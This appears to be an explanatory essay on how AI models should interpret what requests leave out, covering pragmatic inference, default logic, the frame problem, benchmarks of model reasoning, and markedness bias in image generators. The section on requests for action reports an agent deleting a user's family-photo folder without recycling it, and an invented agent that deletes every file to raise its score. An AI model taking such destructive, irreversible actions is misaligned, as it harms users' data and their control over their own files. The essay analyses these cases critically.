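Probability theory offers a way to calculate how much a hearer should infer from an omission. In the rational speech act model, speakers choose their words by predicting how a listener will interpret them, and listeners work backwards from the words to what the speaker probably meant. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016), in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference*, describe the basic version. If the speaker knows the facts, it has four steps, in which w is a possible state of the world, u is an utterance, P(w) is how probable w was beforehand, and ∝ means "is proportional to":

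- A literal listener rules out every state in which u is false: L₀(w | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(w) × P(w). Here ⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if u is true in w, and 0 otherwise.
- An utterance is more useful to the speaker the more probability it leads this listener to give to the truth, and less useful the more it costs to say: U(u | w) = log L₀(w | u) − c(u).
- The speaker tends to choose more useful utterances: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(λ × U(u | w)). The higher λ is, the more reliably the speaker picks the most useful one.
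- A pragmatic listener takes the speaker's choice into account: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) × P(w).

Bergen and colleagues illustrate the model with a class that has taken a test. Suppose that "all the students passed" and "some but not all passed" are equally likely, that saying either word takes no effort, and that λ is 1. A literal listener who hears "some passed" gives each state a probability of 50%. A speaker who knows that everyone passed says "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third, while a speaker who knows that only some passed always says "some". A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore gives "not all" a probability of 75%. If λ is 4, that probability rises to 94%.

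The same formulas show why speakers leave out usual values. Suppose that 80% of the nurses in a hospital are women, and a visitor describes meeting a nurse there. (The numbers in the nurse and parrot examples are invented.) If the nurse was a woman, "a nurse" already gives the listener an 80% chance of being right, so adding "female" helps much less than adding "male" would for a man. With λ at 2.7 and a cost of 1.3 for the extra word, the visitor mentions a female nurse's sex about 5% of the time and a male nurse's about 70% of the time.

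If the visitor just says "a nurse", the listener can compare the two ways this could have happened:

- The nurse was a woman and the visitor didn't mention it: 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.
- The nurse was a man and the visitor didn't mention it: 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06.

Because the speaker left out the nurse's sex, the probability that the nurse was a woman rises from 80% to 0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.06), or about 93%.

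When people ask for a picture of a nurse, the listener needs to know what each person wants, but many have no preference.

| What the person wants | Share of people | How many of them say so | Share who want this but don't say so |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman | 15% | 30% | 10.5% |
| A man | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| Doesn't mind | 80% | 0% | 80% |

Altogether, 91% of people don't mention the nurse's sex. Of these, about 88% (80 ÷ 91) don't mind, about 12% want a woman, and fewer than 1% want a man.

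The same omission means different things in a description and in a request. If a visitor describes a nurse without mentioning the nurse's sex, the nurse is probably a woman. A user who leaves it out when asking for a picture of a nurse probably has no preference, since people needn't have a preference about the sex of a nurse in a picture, even though any nurse the visitor describes must have a sex.

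A picture of a female nurse would satisfy more than 99% of the users who don't mention sex, because it suits both those who want a woman and those who have no preference. A picture of a male nurse would satisfy about 88%. Drawing a woman is therefore the safer choice for any one request, but most of these users were not asking for one. If a system always drew a woman, 1,000 such users would get 1,000 female nurses, although about 880 of them had no preference.

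People who leave an attribute out of a request may still care about it. Suppose that 90% of people who ask for a picture of a parrot want a live one, but only 1% of them say so. Another 2% want a stuffed one, and 95% of them say so. The other 8% don't mind. Then about 92% of the people who ask only for "a parrot" want a live one. Whether an unstated attribute is presumed or open depends largely on how many people care about it and how many of those would mention it.

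The basic model can't explain Horn's division of labour. If "killed" and "caused to die" have the same literal meaning, the speaker prefers the shorter one to the same degree whatever happened, so a listener learns nothing more from the longer one than from the shorter. Bergen and colleagues solve this by having the speaker and listener start out unsure exactly what each expression means and work the meanings out as they reason about each other.

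The model also needs a list of things the speaker could have said instead. Researchers have usually written these lists by hand, which works for "some" and "all" but not for everything a user might ask for. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) uses language models to supply the alternatives in three models of how people choose and interpret words. The language models were good at proposing alternatives, but when assessing them, they were better at intuitive judgements than at applying the theory's formal measures.

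### How well language models recover implicatures

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026), the most careful of the recent tests, puts the same everyday question in different contexts and tests whether a model can tell what the speaker is implying. "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a stern father says it to a daughter who is playing a game, but when a panicked student says it to classmates, it implies that the student hasn't done the homework. The model chooses from five interpretations, each plausible in some context.

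OpenAI's o3 matched the majority's interpretation on 67% of 400 difficult items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 65% and GPT-5 on 62%. Human annotators averaged 88%. The gap would be smaller on ordinary questions, because Arai and Ren chose these items partly because people and models disagreed on them. GPT-4o scored 82% on the full set of human-checked items. Newer models have since replaced all four.

The kinds of mistakes models make are more informative than their scores. Models often read too much into a detail. In one item, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks the child, with a sheepish expression, to turn the volume down. People took the request literally, but a model chose to interpret it as an apology for not having considered the child's love of music. In another, an older sibling offers to carry some of a younger one's shopping, and a model chose the interpretation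 "You clearly can't handle that by yourself".

A model that makes this kind of mistake with an underspecified request would infer a preference the user didn't have. Arai and Ren found that smaller models did better when prompts warned them against strong or hostile interpretations, or took them through the reasoning step by step. Their best prompts raised GPT-5 nano's score on the full set from 41% to 73% but made little difference to larger models.

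Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, studied remarks that people might type to an assistant, such as "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing", which is really a request for help. They wrote 30 prompts and asked 51 people whether each one mainly sought information, sought guidance or expressed a feeling. GPT-4o agreed with the most common human answer on 26 of them, GPT-4 on 22 and GPT-3.5 on only 10, no better than guessing. People also disagreed with one another, and on the least clear prompt only 43% gave the most common answer.

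Hota and Jokinen then told models what kind of intent each prompt had before the models answered it, and a different group of people rated the answers as more relevant and of higher quality. This suggests that models answer better when they know the user's intent. It doesn't show that they can recognise that intent unaided, since the researchers supplied it. All the models in the study are now several generations old.

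In *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) argue that the difficulty goes beyond individual mistakes. They call a system conversationally aligned if it handles context as people do in conversation, and they set out eleven criteria. For example, a system should keep track of what both sides take for granted, recover implicatures, notice when a conversation has gone wrong, and let users check how it has understood the situation.

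They mainly argue that a prompt has to serve as both the request and its context. People who talk face to face can see where they are and build up shared assumptions as they go. A hearer who is told to cut the cake knows to use a knife and not a lawnmower. But a user has to describe much of the setting to the model. For instance, someone who asks for advice about a "work conflict" without naming an industry may get advice that mixes the customs of companies, universities and gig work.

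Sterken and Kirkpatrick also describe a dilemma about memory. A model that loses the earlier part of a conversation may forget what the user has already settled, but one that keeps everything may apply a detail to the wrong task, for example by answering a question about a bill with advice about a software bug. They think current designs may fundamentally limit how far models can meet the criteria.

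The argument about missing context is convincing, and it applies to Green's pet shop. The clerk knows what kind of shop it is, but a model that receives "I'd like to see a parrot" in an empty chat has no such context. The case for fundamental limits is weaker. Sterken and Kirkpatrick ran no experiments, and some of their examples no longer hold, such as the claim that users can't get a model to be sarcastic without breaking its safeguards. Several of their suggested remedies, such as having the model confirm which region the user has in mind, don't require a new kind of model.

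## Default rules that give way to new information

When a customer in a pet shop asks to see a parrot, the clerk assumes that the bird should be alive, but drops that assumption if the customer explains that it is for a glass case in a museum. Reasoning is nonmonotonic when new information can lead someone to withdraw a conclusion. Logicians and AI researchers began to formalise it in the late 1970s, and one can use their methods to work out which assumptions about a request to keep and which to drop.

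### Why ordinary deduction isn't enough

In ordinary deduction, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. Logicians call this property monotony. For example, if all squares have four sides and a tile is square, then the tile has four sides, whatever else anyone discovers about it.

People who hear that Tweety is a bird assume that it flies because they have heard nothing to the contrary, but ordinary deduction can't treat a lack of information as a reason. Suppose a program stores "All birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", and concludes that Tweety flies. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" and "Penguins don't fly" creates a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Changing the rule to "All birds except penguins fly" is still wrong about kiwis, ostriches, newly hatched chicks and birds with a broken wing. Even with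 a complete list of exceptions, the program would have to prove that Tweety was none of them before it could conclude that Tweety flies.

Language models often can't wait for more information. Antoniou (1999), in a tutorial on default logic, gives the example of medical treatment, which may have to begin before slow and extensive tests are complete. The test results may then change the diagnosis.

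### Reiter's default rules

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treats default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn. His default rules have three parts:

- The prerequisite is something the reasoner must already have established, such as that Tweety is a bird.
- The justification is something that must be consistent with what the reasoner accepts, such as that Tweety flies. Nobody has to prove it.
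- The conclusion is what the reasoner may then add, in this case that Tweety flies.

Logicians write this rule as Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x). The justification and the conclusion are the same here, as in most everyday defaults, but they can differ.

An extension is a set of beliefs that someone could reasonably hold, given certain facts and default rules. *Reiter's logic for default reasoning*, a short formal summary, defines it by a test. Take a proposed set of beliefs E, and build the smallest set G that meets three conditions:

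1. G contains all the facts.
2. G contains everything that follows from its own contents by ordinary deduction.
3. If G contains a rule's prerequisite, and E doesn't contain the negation of any of its justifications, then G contains the rule's conclusion.

If G turns out to be the same as E, then E is an extension.

Suppose the only fact is that Tweety is a bird. If E includes "Tweety is a bird" but nothing about flying, it fails the test, because the rule applies and G contains "Tweety flies", which E lacks. Adding "Tweety flies" to E makes the two sets match. But if the facts also include "Tweety doesn't fly", the rule can't apply, and Tweety doesn't fly in the only extension.

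### Assuming that nothing unusual is going on

A travel agent searches a database for a direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk, finds none, and tells the client there isn't one. In this example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), the agent assumes that anything the database doesn't imply is false, which is called the closed-world assumption.

The closed-world assumption resembles Levinson's omission heuristic, and it suits the same kind of case. A caterer who receives a guest list shouldn't lay places for anyone else. But a user who asks for a picture of a soldier without mentioning boots would still expect the soldier to wear them. The assumption can even produce contradictions. If a hotel advertises "a bath or a shower" in every room, a program can't prove that room 12 has a bath, and it can't prove that the room has a shower, so it would conclude that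 the room has neither, which contradicts the advertisement.

The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed minimising exceptions instead. He rephrased "birds fly" as "all birds that are not abnormal fly", and added the assumption that as few things are abnormal as the facts allow. He called this circumscription. If A(P) states the facts, with P as the set of abnormal things, the circumscribed version is:

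A(P) ∧ ¬∃Q [A(Q) ∧ Q < P]

This means that P fits the facts and no smaller set Q within P also fits them. If all we know about Tweety is that it is a bird, the smallest set that fits is empty, so Tweety is normal and flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes this as presuming that a situation has no more oddities than our knowledge requires. This also describes well what people expect from a picture. A parrot that is dead, on fire or wearing a hat has an oddity that a request for a parrot didn't call for. Circumscription is harder to use in a program, because no procedure can list everything that follows from formulas of this kind.

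Sometimes two defaults conflict. Birds usually fly and penguins usually don't, but every penguin is a bird. Under the specificity principle, the rule about the narrower class overrides the rule about the broader one, so a penguin presumably doesn't fly. Likewise, soldiers usually wear uniforms, but soldiers on leave usually don't.

Reiter's logic doesn't include this principle. With only the two rules about flying, it produces one extension in which a penguin flies and another in which it doesn't. Whoever writes the rules has to rank them or build the exception into the broader one, as in Bird(x) : Flies(x) ∧ ¬Penguin(x) / Flies(x). Rules can also be ranked by criteria other than specificity. Lawyers prefer a later statute to an earlier one, and OpenAI ranks instructions by who gave them, though it lets context override many of its defaults.

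### Drawing a soldier

Suppose that a system uses these default rules for pictures of soldiers:

1. A soldier is in uniform.
2. A soldier belongs to the present day.
3. A picture with a past date follows real history.
4. If a picture follows real history and shows a German soldier in 1943, the soldier wears a German uniform of the time, is a man, and is white.

Each rule applies only if its conclusion is consistent with everything else the system accepts. Rule 4 combines three rules with the same prerequisite, so evidence against one conclusion leaves the other two in place. All three are defaults, because some soldiers in the German army of 1943 came from Asia and North Africa, and women served with it as auxiliaries.

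A user starts with "Draw a soldier". Rules 1 and 2 apply, so the system concludes that the soldier is in uniform and from the present day. Rules 3 and 4 don't apply because the request gives no date. The system has no other rule about sex or skin colour, so it leaves both open.

The user adds "German, 1943". The system withdraws "present day", which the date contradicts, and keeps "in uniform". Rule 3 now applies, and its conclusion satisfies the prerequisite of rule 4, so the system infers that the soldier is a white man in a German uniform of the time.

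Then the user adds "for an alternate-history novel", so the system withdraws the conclusion that the picture follows real history. That conclusion was the prerequisite for rule 4, so the system also withdraws the three conclusions it drew from that rule. It keeps the year and the nationality because the user stated them, and by rule 1 it still concludes that the soldier wears a uniform of some kind. It no longer has a reason to conclude that the soldier is a man, but this doesn't justify concluding that the soldier is a woman.

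Finally, the user writes "She is a Black paratrooper in a dark green uniform". These details are now facts about the picture, and no default can override them. This would be true even if the user had never mentioned a novel.

| The user has added | Period | Uniform | Sex | Skin colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Draw a soldier" | present day | present-day uniform | open | open |
| "German, 1943" | 1943 | German, of the time | man | white |
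| "for an alternate-history novel" | 1943 | some uniform | open | open |
| the description | 1943 | dark green, paratrooper's | woman | Black |

The setting "German, 1943" fixes the uniform only if the user means the real 1943, which rule 3 presumes. Even fixed attributes can therefore depend on a default about which world the picture belongs to.

The third step is debatable, because many alternate-history novels change one event and keep most of the rest. If Germany wins the battle of Stalingrad in the novel, its soldiers probably still wear the same uniforms. Logicians call this the drowning problem. Penguins are exceptional birds because they can't fly, so a very cautious reasoner might stop assuming that they have wings. Rule 3 has the same problem, since one departure from history removes every conclusion that depends on history.

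One could drop rule 3 and keep each historical default until the user describes a change that affects it. The philosopher Robert Koons suggests looking at causes. Strong flight muscles are causally connected with flying, so one shouldn't assume that penguins have them, but one can still assume that penguins share properties of birds that are unrelated to flight. For the novel, a model could ask which event turned out differently. If it can't ask, keeping the German uniform is probably the better guess, because readers still have to recognise the soldier as German.

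### When defaults conflict

Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists, and Republicans usually aren't. Neither group is part of the other, so we can't use specificity to decide whether to expect Nixon to be a pacifist. Logicians call this example the Nixon diamond, after the shape of its diagram.

The Nixon example has two extensions. A reasoner who first applies the rule that Quakers are usually pacifists concludes that Nixon is a pacifist, and then can't apply the rule that Republicans usually aren't, because its conclusion would contradict the first. A reasoner who starts with the rule about Republicans concludes that Nixon is not a pacifist.

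A credulous reasoner accepts as many default conclusions as consistency allows, so it picks one extension. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what all the extensions share, so it reaches no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects credulous reasoning with practical decisions, in which people set out the possible conclusions and then choose one on other grounds. Sceptical reasoning is more useful for deciding what to believe.

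A request for "a nurse in a medieval monastery" can produce the same kind of conflict. Suppose a system has one rule that nurses are women and another that people in medieval monasteries are men. Neither rule is more specific, so neither overrides the other. A credulous system assumes one sex and draws it, while a sceptical system leaves the sex open.

A story can refer to "the nurse" for several pages without mentioning the nurse's sex. A system that produces four pictures can instead use both extensions, showing a female nurse in some pictures and a male nurse in others.

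Even a sceptical system can draw some conclusions about the nurse. A man in the monastery is probably a monk and a woman there is probably a nun, and either would wear a habit. Both extensions therefore contain the habit, although they differ on who is wearing it. Logicians call this a floating conclusion. They disagree about whether to accept it, because both of the arguments for it might be wrong. For example, the nurse might be a woman from the village. The philosopher John Horty thinks floating conclusions are acceptable when they are valuable and mistakes do little harm. By that standard, the picture can include a habit.

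The conflict arose only because the system had a general rule about nurses and another about monasteries, but no specific rule about nurses in monasteries. Better historical knowledge would supply one. The rule that nurses are women comes from the modern profession. In a medieval men's monastery, a monk called the infirmarian looked after the sick. The specific rule overrides both general ones, so the best single picture shows a monk.

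### Requests for action

When a user asks for an action, most of the attributes the request leaves out already have values, and the default is to leave them as they are. Someone who asks a decorator to paint the front door blue expects the lock and the furniture to stay the same. A request for a picture is different because the system has to supply the missing values itself.

In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that this default is surprisingly hard to express in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. If a program is told only that painting changes an object's colour and that moving changes its position, it can't prove that the object is blue in the garden, because moving it might have changed its colour again.

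A programmer can add a statement, called a frame axiom, for every property that an action doesn't change. But with 100 actions and 500 properties, this could take nearly 50,000 axioms. The axiom that moving an object doesn't change its colour would also be false if someone moved the object into a pot of paint. The frame problem is how to avoid writing all these axioms. *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (1985), an abstract in McCarthy's files, states the default that researchers wanted to formalise: "Generally, things remain as they were". Ordinary deduction can't express this default because nobody can list all its exceptions in advance.

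Assuming as little change as possible doesn't fully solve the problem. In an example Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person. The victim should die. But a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, and the victim survives, requires no more exceptions to the default. Researchers have since found solutions that handle such cases well enough for logic-based AI.

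Philosophers asked the broader question of how anyone can know that they have considered all the relevant effects of an action, which Jerry Fodor compared to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the teapot stays where it was, but a spoon resting in the cup moves too. An assistant that tidies a desktop has the same difficulty, because moving a folder leaves its contents intact but may break a program that looks for the folder in its old location.

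"Clean up my desktop" is a hard request because it calls for changes without saying what to change. If the assistant changed only what the user mentioned, it would do nothing. A sensible compromise is to let it move files but not delete or edit them. Anthropic's *Organize files by what's in them*, a guide to tidying a desktop with its Claude Cowork agent, lists rules about what to keep, archive or delete as optional, so the agent needs a safe default for users who don't give any.

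According to the AI Incident Database, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov reported in February 2026 that Claude Cowork had deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos. He had asked it to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. Apple's support staff later helped to recover the photos. In a screenshot quoted by Futurism, the agent wrote that its script had removed a folder it took to be empty. It had apparently understood the request well enough but was wrong about the folder. The command also bypassed the Trash, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, so the usual safeguard against such mistakes was missing.

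The AI researcher Stuart Russell described a more general danger in a reply to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014) on the website Edge. He wrote that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

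In an invented example, an agent has 180 seconds to clear 180 files from a desktop. Each file takes three seconds to file or one second to delete. The agent's objective counts the files cleared, whether filed or deleted. To get the highest score, it must delete all 180, because filing even one would leave 177 seconds for the other 179. The number of deletions isn't in the objective, but it ends up at its maximum because deleting saves time.

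With 540 seconds, the agent could file everything. It would get the same score for deleting everything, so the objective would give it no reason to prefer either. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell, similarly notes that the push towards extremes isn't obvious when the objective needs only plausible values. Russell allows for this by saying "often". His warning applies best when the system is under pressure to score as highly as possible and the things people care about conflict with a higher score. An objective that also penalises unrequested changes can help an assistant resist this pressure.

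### Do language models withdraw their conclusions?

Work in 2024, including papers by Allaway and colleagues and by Leidinger and colleagues, found that language models' reasoning about general statements and their exceptions was only partly nonmonotonic. In a larger test, *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) gave 28 models questions based on 20 patterns of default reasoning, including the penguin and the Nixon diamond. A typical question gives the ‌statements "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog" and asks whether one can reasonably infer that David has a tail. Some versions use invented words such as "zarpies", so that a model can't rely on what it learned about dogs in training.

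On the 15 least controversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus was right 97% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96% and an early GPT-4 94%, where guessing would give 50%. Most models also did well when the premises contradicted the default conclusion. They were worse at telling a default from a strict rule. Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked whether the conclusion of the simplest pattern follows deductively. It doesn't, because "Dogs have a tail" allows exceptions, but on average the models rejected the inference only 25% of the time. Some may have read the sentence as "All dogs have a tail", while others may have tended to answer yes.

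These questions present all the information at once, so they don't test whether a model revises its conclusions as new facts arrive. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests this with conversations that add one fact at a time. After each fact, the model labels a conclusion as holding, not holding or unknown. In the conversations about default rules, it also labels the new fact as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or making no difference. All the names are invented, and a program computes the correct answers from the rules.

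Most of the nine models took account of supporting facts much more readily than facts that should have changed their answers. When a new fact defeated a conclusion that GPT-5.1 had accepted from a default rule, the model gave the correct new answer only 3.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini did so 20% of the time, although it correctly labelled 95% of these facts as weakening the conclusion. It could recognise the effect of a new fact without revising its answer. A model with the same fault might acknowledge that a novel is alternate history and still draw the same soldier as before.

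Other results were better. Gemma-4-31B was only about nine percentage points less accurate on defeating facts than on supporting ones. Qwen3-32B's gap fell from 67 points to about one when it reasoned at length before answering. GPT-5.1's gap was 25 points instead of 94 on questions about what members of a category inherit from it. The comparison between models is imperfect because Sadhu and colleagues chose which turns to compare according to each model's previous answer. They also didn't test people.

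Reasoning at length had the opposite effect for Kirkpatrick and Sterken. Among the models that scored above 75% without step-by-step reasoning, asking for it lowered accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. Some errors came from models treating defaults as strict rules, or rejecting them because they weren't certain. The two results are probably compatible. Most of the older models had learned to reason aloud only when prompted, whereas Qwen3-32B has a separate mode for extended reasoning. The tasks also differ, since withdrawing a conclusion requires tracking several rules, while accepting "David has a tail" doesn't.

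*ABD* (2026) reverses the task by giving eleven models a set of small artificial worlds in which a default sometimes fails, and asking for a rule that describes the exceptions. Stronger models soon find rules that work, so the test also has to measure how well they do it. This is closer to what an assistant needs to do when a user keeps correcting its guesses, because the assistant has to work out which kinds of case the corrections cover.

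These tests show that a model can know a default and its exceptions and still fail to withdraw a conclusion during a conversation. However, none of the tests involved pictures or ordinary requests, and newer models have surpassed most of those tested.

### Source and strength

The main objection to default logic is that it specifies the form of a default but not where it comes from or how strong it is. Reiter's notation can express "parrots in pictures are alive" and "doctors in pictures are men" equally well, and a rule that holds 99% of the time looks the same as one that holds 60% of the time. Someone has to decide which rules to include, and most disagreement about underspecified requests is about that decision.

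One alternative is to replace default rules with probabilities. The probability that something flies is high if it is a bird and low if it is a penguin, so new information can lower a probability as easily as raise it. This approach requires no separate rule for preferring more specific information, since one should always use all the available evidence. The strength of a default is its probability. When the user mentions the alternate-history novel, a model can lower the probability of "German uniform" a little, rather than simply keeping or withdrawing it, and make larger reductions for details the novel is likely to change.

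Suppose that 90% of nurses and 5% of people in medieval monasteries are women. These figures alone don't determine what share of nurses in medieval monasteries are women. If being a nurse and being in a monastery are independent given a person's sex, and the sexes are otherwise equally common, the odds that such a nurse is a woman are 9/1 × 1/19, or 9 to 19, which is a probability of about 32%. But the two aren't independent, because monks did much of the nursing. Estimating the true figure therefore requires the same historical knowledge that a more specific default rule would have needed.

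Frequency can't be the only source of defaults. Kirkpatrick and Sterken point out that "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false although most Canadians are, while people accept "Ducks lay eggs" although only females do. A combination of usual values can also be uncommon. If soldiers have ten independent attributes, and 90% of soldiers have the usual value for each, only about 35% have all ten usual values. A system that fills every gap with the usual value will keep drawing a soldier who differs from most real soldiers in at least one of these attributes.

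An assistant should also consider how much harm a wrong guess would do, not only how likely the guess is to be right. If it is 95% sure nobody needs a folder, it should still leave the folder alone, because a tidier screen isn't worth a one in twenty chance of losing someone's family photos. The same confidence is enough for deciding whether a soldier in a picture wears boots.

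## Which people models assume when none are described

Someone who reads "The CEO resigned this morning" may well picture a man. A reporter might write "the female CEO", but hardly anyone writes "the male CEO". A language model trained on such writing may assume a person is a man whenever a request doesn't specify their sex.

### Social markedness and exnomination

"CEO" is an unmarked term and "female CEO" is a marked one, like "lion" and "lioness". The linguist Linda Waugh argued in *Marked and unmarked* (1982) that the same contrast exists between social groups. She applied it to pairs such as blackness and whiteness, or homosexuality and heterosexuality, according to Brekhus's *Marked and Unmarked* (2024). People draw attention to the marked member of each pair and pass over the unmarked one. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) cites Waugh's observation that American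 writers often mention race when a person isn't white but usually leave it out when the person is.

Brekhus illustrates the idea with Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel *The Scarlet Letter*. The townspeople make Hester Prynne wear an "A" for "adulteress", but nobody makes her neighbours wear "ML" for "marital loyalist". An unmarked group may not even have a familiar name. Many people know the word "asexual", but few know "allosexual", the term for someone who isn't asexual.

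Cheng and colleagues connect social marking with power, since the group people leave unmarked tends to be the dominant one. Group size alone doesn't explain marking, because women are marked even though they are about half of all people.

Exnomination is the treatment of a dominant group as a norm that nobody needs to name. Ferreira (2024), in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, distinguishes it from stereotyping. An image generator that puts African people in run-down surroundings is stereotyping them. Exnomination occurs when a generator shows only white people unless the user asks for someone else, which leaves everyone else out even if none of its pictures are insulting. OpenAI tried to make its pictures less uniform by adding words such as "Asian female" to prompts such as "doctor". *Now you see me, now you don't* (Alfano, Abedin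 and colleagues, 2024) identifies this remedy as a sign of exnomination, because other groups appeared only once somebody had named them.

### Reporting bias

Reporting bias is people's tendency to leave out what is obvious and mention what is surprising or relevant. Most bananas people see are yellow, but "green banana" tends to be more common in text than "yellow banana". Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025), in *Introducing MARB*, trace this habit to Grice's maxim of Quantity and Levinson's stereotype heuristic. In their example from a collection of captioned photographs, one caption describes "a little girl in a pink dress" and another "an Asian girl in a pink dress". The first girl is white, and the caption writer apparently didn't think that worth mentioning.

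They also counted how often words for race came directly before "woman" and "man" in 20 billion words of online news. For every 10,000 uses of "woman", "Black" came before it about 160 times, "white" 48 times and "Asian" 13 times. For "man", the figures were about 130, 53 and 5. Writers therefore mentioned race more often for women, except when the person was white.

Larger groups tended to get more mentions, but not in proportion to their size. The United States has roughly five times as many white people as Black people, yet "Black woman" was more than three times as common as "white woman". If Black and white women were in the news in proportion to their numbers, writers would be more than 15 times as likely to mention that a woman is Black as that she is white.

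### How a model could learn from what writers leave out

Suppose that a model learns from 1,000 articles about CEOs, of whom 700 are men and 300 are women. (These numbers are invented.) Writers add "male" for 1% of the men and "female" for 30% of the women. Two habits could then develop as follows:

1. The writers' choices produce 7 articles about a "male CEO", 90 about a "female CEO" and 903 about a "CEO".
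2. Of the 903 articles that just say "CEO", 693 are about men. That is 77%, although only 70% of the CEOs are men.
3. The model learns to predict the next word. Names and pronouns later in each article reveal the CEO's sex, so the model learns that "he" usually follows "the CEO".
4. When a user asks for a story about a CEO, the model writes about a man 77% of the time if it follows these proportions, and every time if it always picks the likeliest word.
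5. Writers who mention that a CEO is a woman often do so because the article is about that, for example because she is the first to run the company. The model learns that such remarks follow "female CEO". A user who asks for a story about a female CEO may then get one about sexism, when they wanted one about a takeover.

Image generators can learn the same habits from captions. If photographs captioned "a girl" mostly show white girls, while photographs of Asian girls are captioned "an Asian girl", a generator asked for "a girl" will usually show a white one.

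Reporting bias can also have the opposite effect. A model that learned only from adjectives would predict that bananas are usually green and CEOs are usually women. Pronouns correct the mistake about CEOs, but English grammar doesn't mark the colour of a banana. Race is an intermediate case because no pronoun marks it, but names and places in the text give hints. A model may therefore learn more about the usual race of a doctor from captions than from articles.

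Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez tested part of this account with a dataset called MARB (Marked Attribute and Reporting Bias). They took 28,500 English sentences from the web that contain "a person", "a woman" or "a man", and made versions of each that add a description related to race, queerness or disability. For example, "I was talking to a woman" becomes "I was talking to a trans woman".

They then measured how much each addition raised a model's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. They tested three older models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) on the sentences about race, and three newer ones (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B) on those about queerness.

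For all six models, adding any kind of description of a person made the sentences less probable on the whole, but the drop was smaller for women than for men. Among the racial terms, this difference was largest for "Asian", which matches the pattern in the news. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez suggest that writers more readily mention a woman's other marked attributes because being a woman is already marked.

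The results don't show as clearly that the models treat white people as the norm. If the models did, "white" should have been one of the most surprising words to add, but "white" and "black" were the two least surprising. Both words are common in American debates about race, so the models may simply have learned how often people use them. Adding a word also changes a sentence's length, which affects perplexity. The experiment can't establish where the pattern came from, because nobody trained comparison models on text without reporting bias.

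### What models add when someone names a group

*Marked Personas* had already applied social markedness to language models in 2023. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself" and collected 2,700 descriptions covering 15 combinations of race and gender. They treated white people and men as the unmarked groups, and looked for words that were significantly more common in descriptions of a marked group than in descriptions of the unmarked ones.

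White characters had blue eyes, freckles and fair hair. The words that distinguished other groups included "culture", "heritage" and "proud". Asian women were described as "petite" and "delicate", and Black women as having "strength" and "resilience". In stories, apart from explicit labels, only neutral words such as "town" and "shop" distinguished the unmarked groups, while Asian characters did martial arts.

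Hardly any of these words are insulting. Cheng and colleagues use Grice's maxim of Relation ("be relevant") to explain the problem. In GPT-3.5's output, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women. A reader who assumes the word is relevant may infer that independence is unusual in a woman.

Over-description matters for underspecified requests because a user who states one attribute has not stated the others. For example, if a user asks for a story about a Black woman who opens a shop and the model adds a struggle against hardship that the user didn't ask for, it has treated her race as a cue for the plot.

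The study can't show whom the models assumed by default, since every prompt named a race, a gender or both. Cheng and colleagues also decided in advance which groups were unmarked. They tested only in English, and mainly on two OpenAI models that are now several generations old.

### Pictures of people nobody described

OpenAI has measured what its image generators do when the prompt doesn't describe the person. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the image generation it added to GPT-4o in March 2025 with its predecessor, DALL·E 3. The prompts asked for one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", or for a group, such as three construction workers. The results for one person were as follows:

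| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that produced both sexes in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |
| Entropy for sex | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Entropy for race | 0.13 | 0.36 |

OpenAI calls a prompt's results heterogeneous if 20 tries produce more than one value of an attribute. GPT-4o's results were heterogeneous for sex on 46% of prompts, so on the other 54% all 20 pictures showed the same sex. This measure can make a system look more varied than it is, because a single exception in 20 pictures makes the results heterogeneous. A system that drew a man 95% of the time would produce at least one woman on 64% of prompts.

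Entropy measures how evenly the results are spread. If a share p of the pictures show men and the rest show women, it is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

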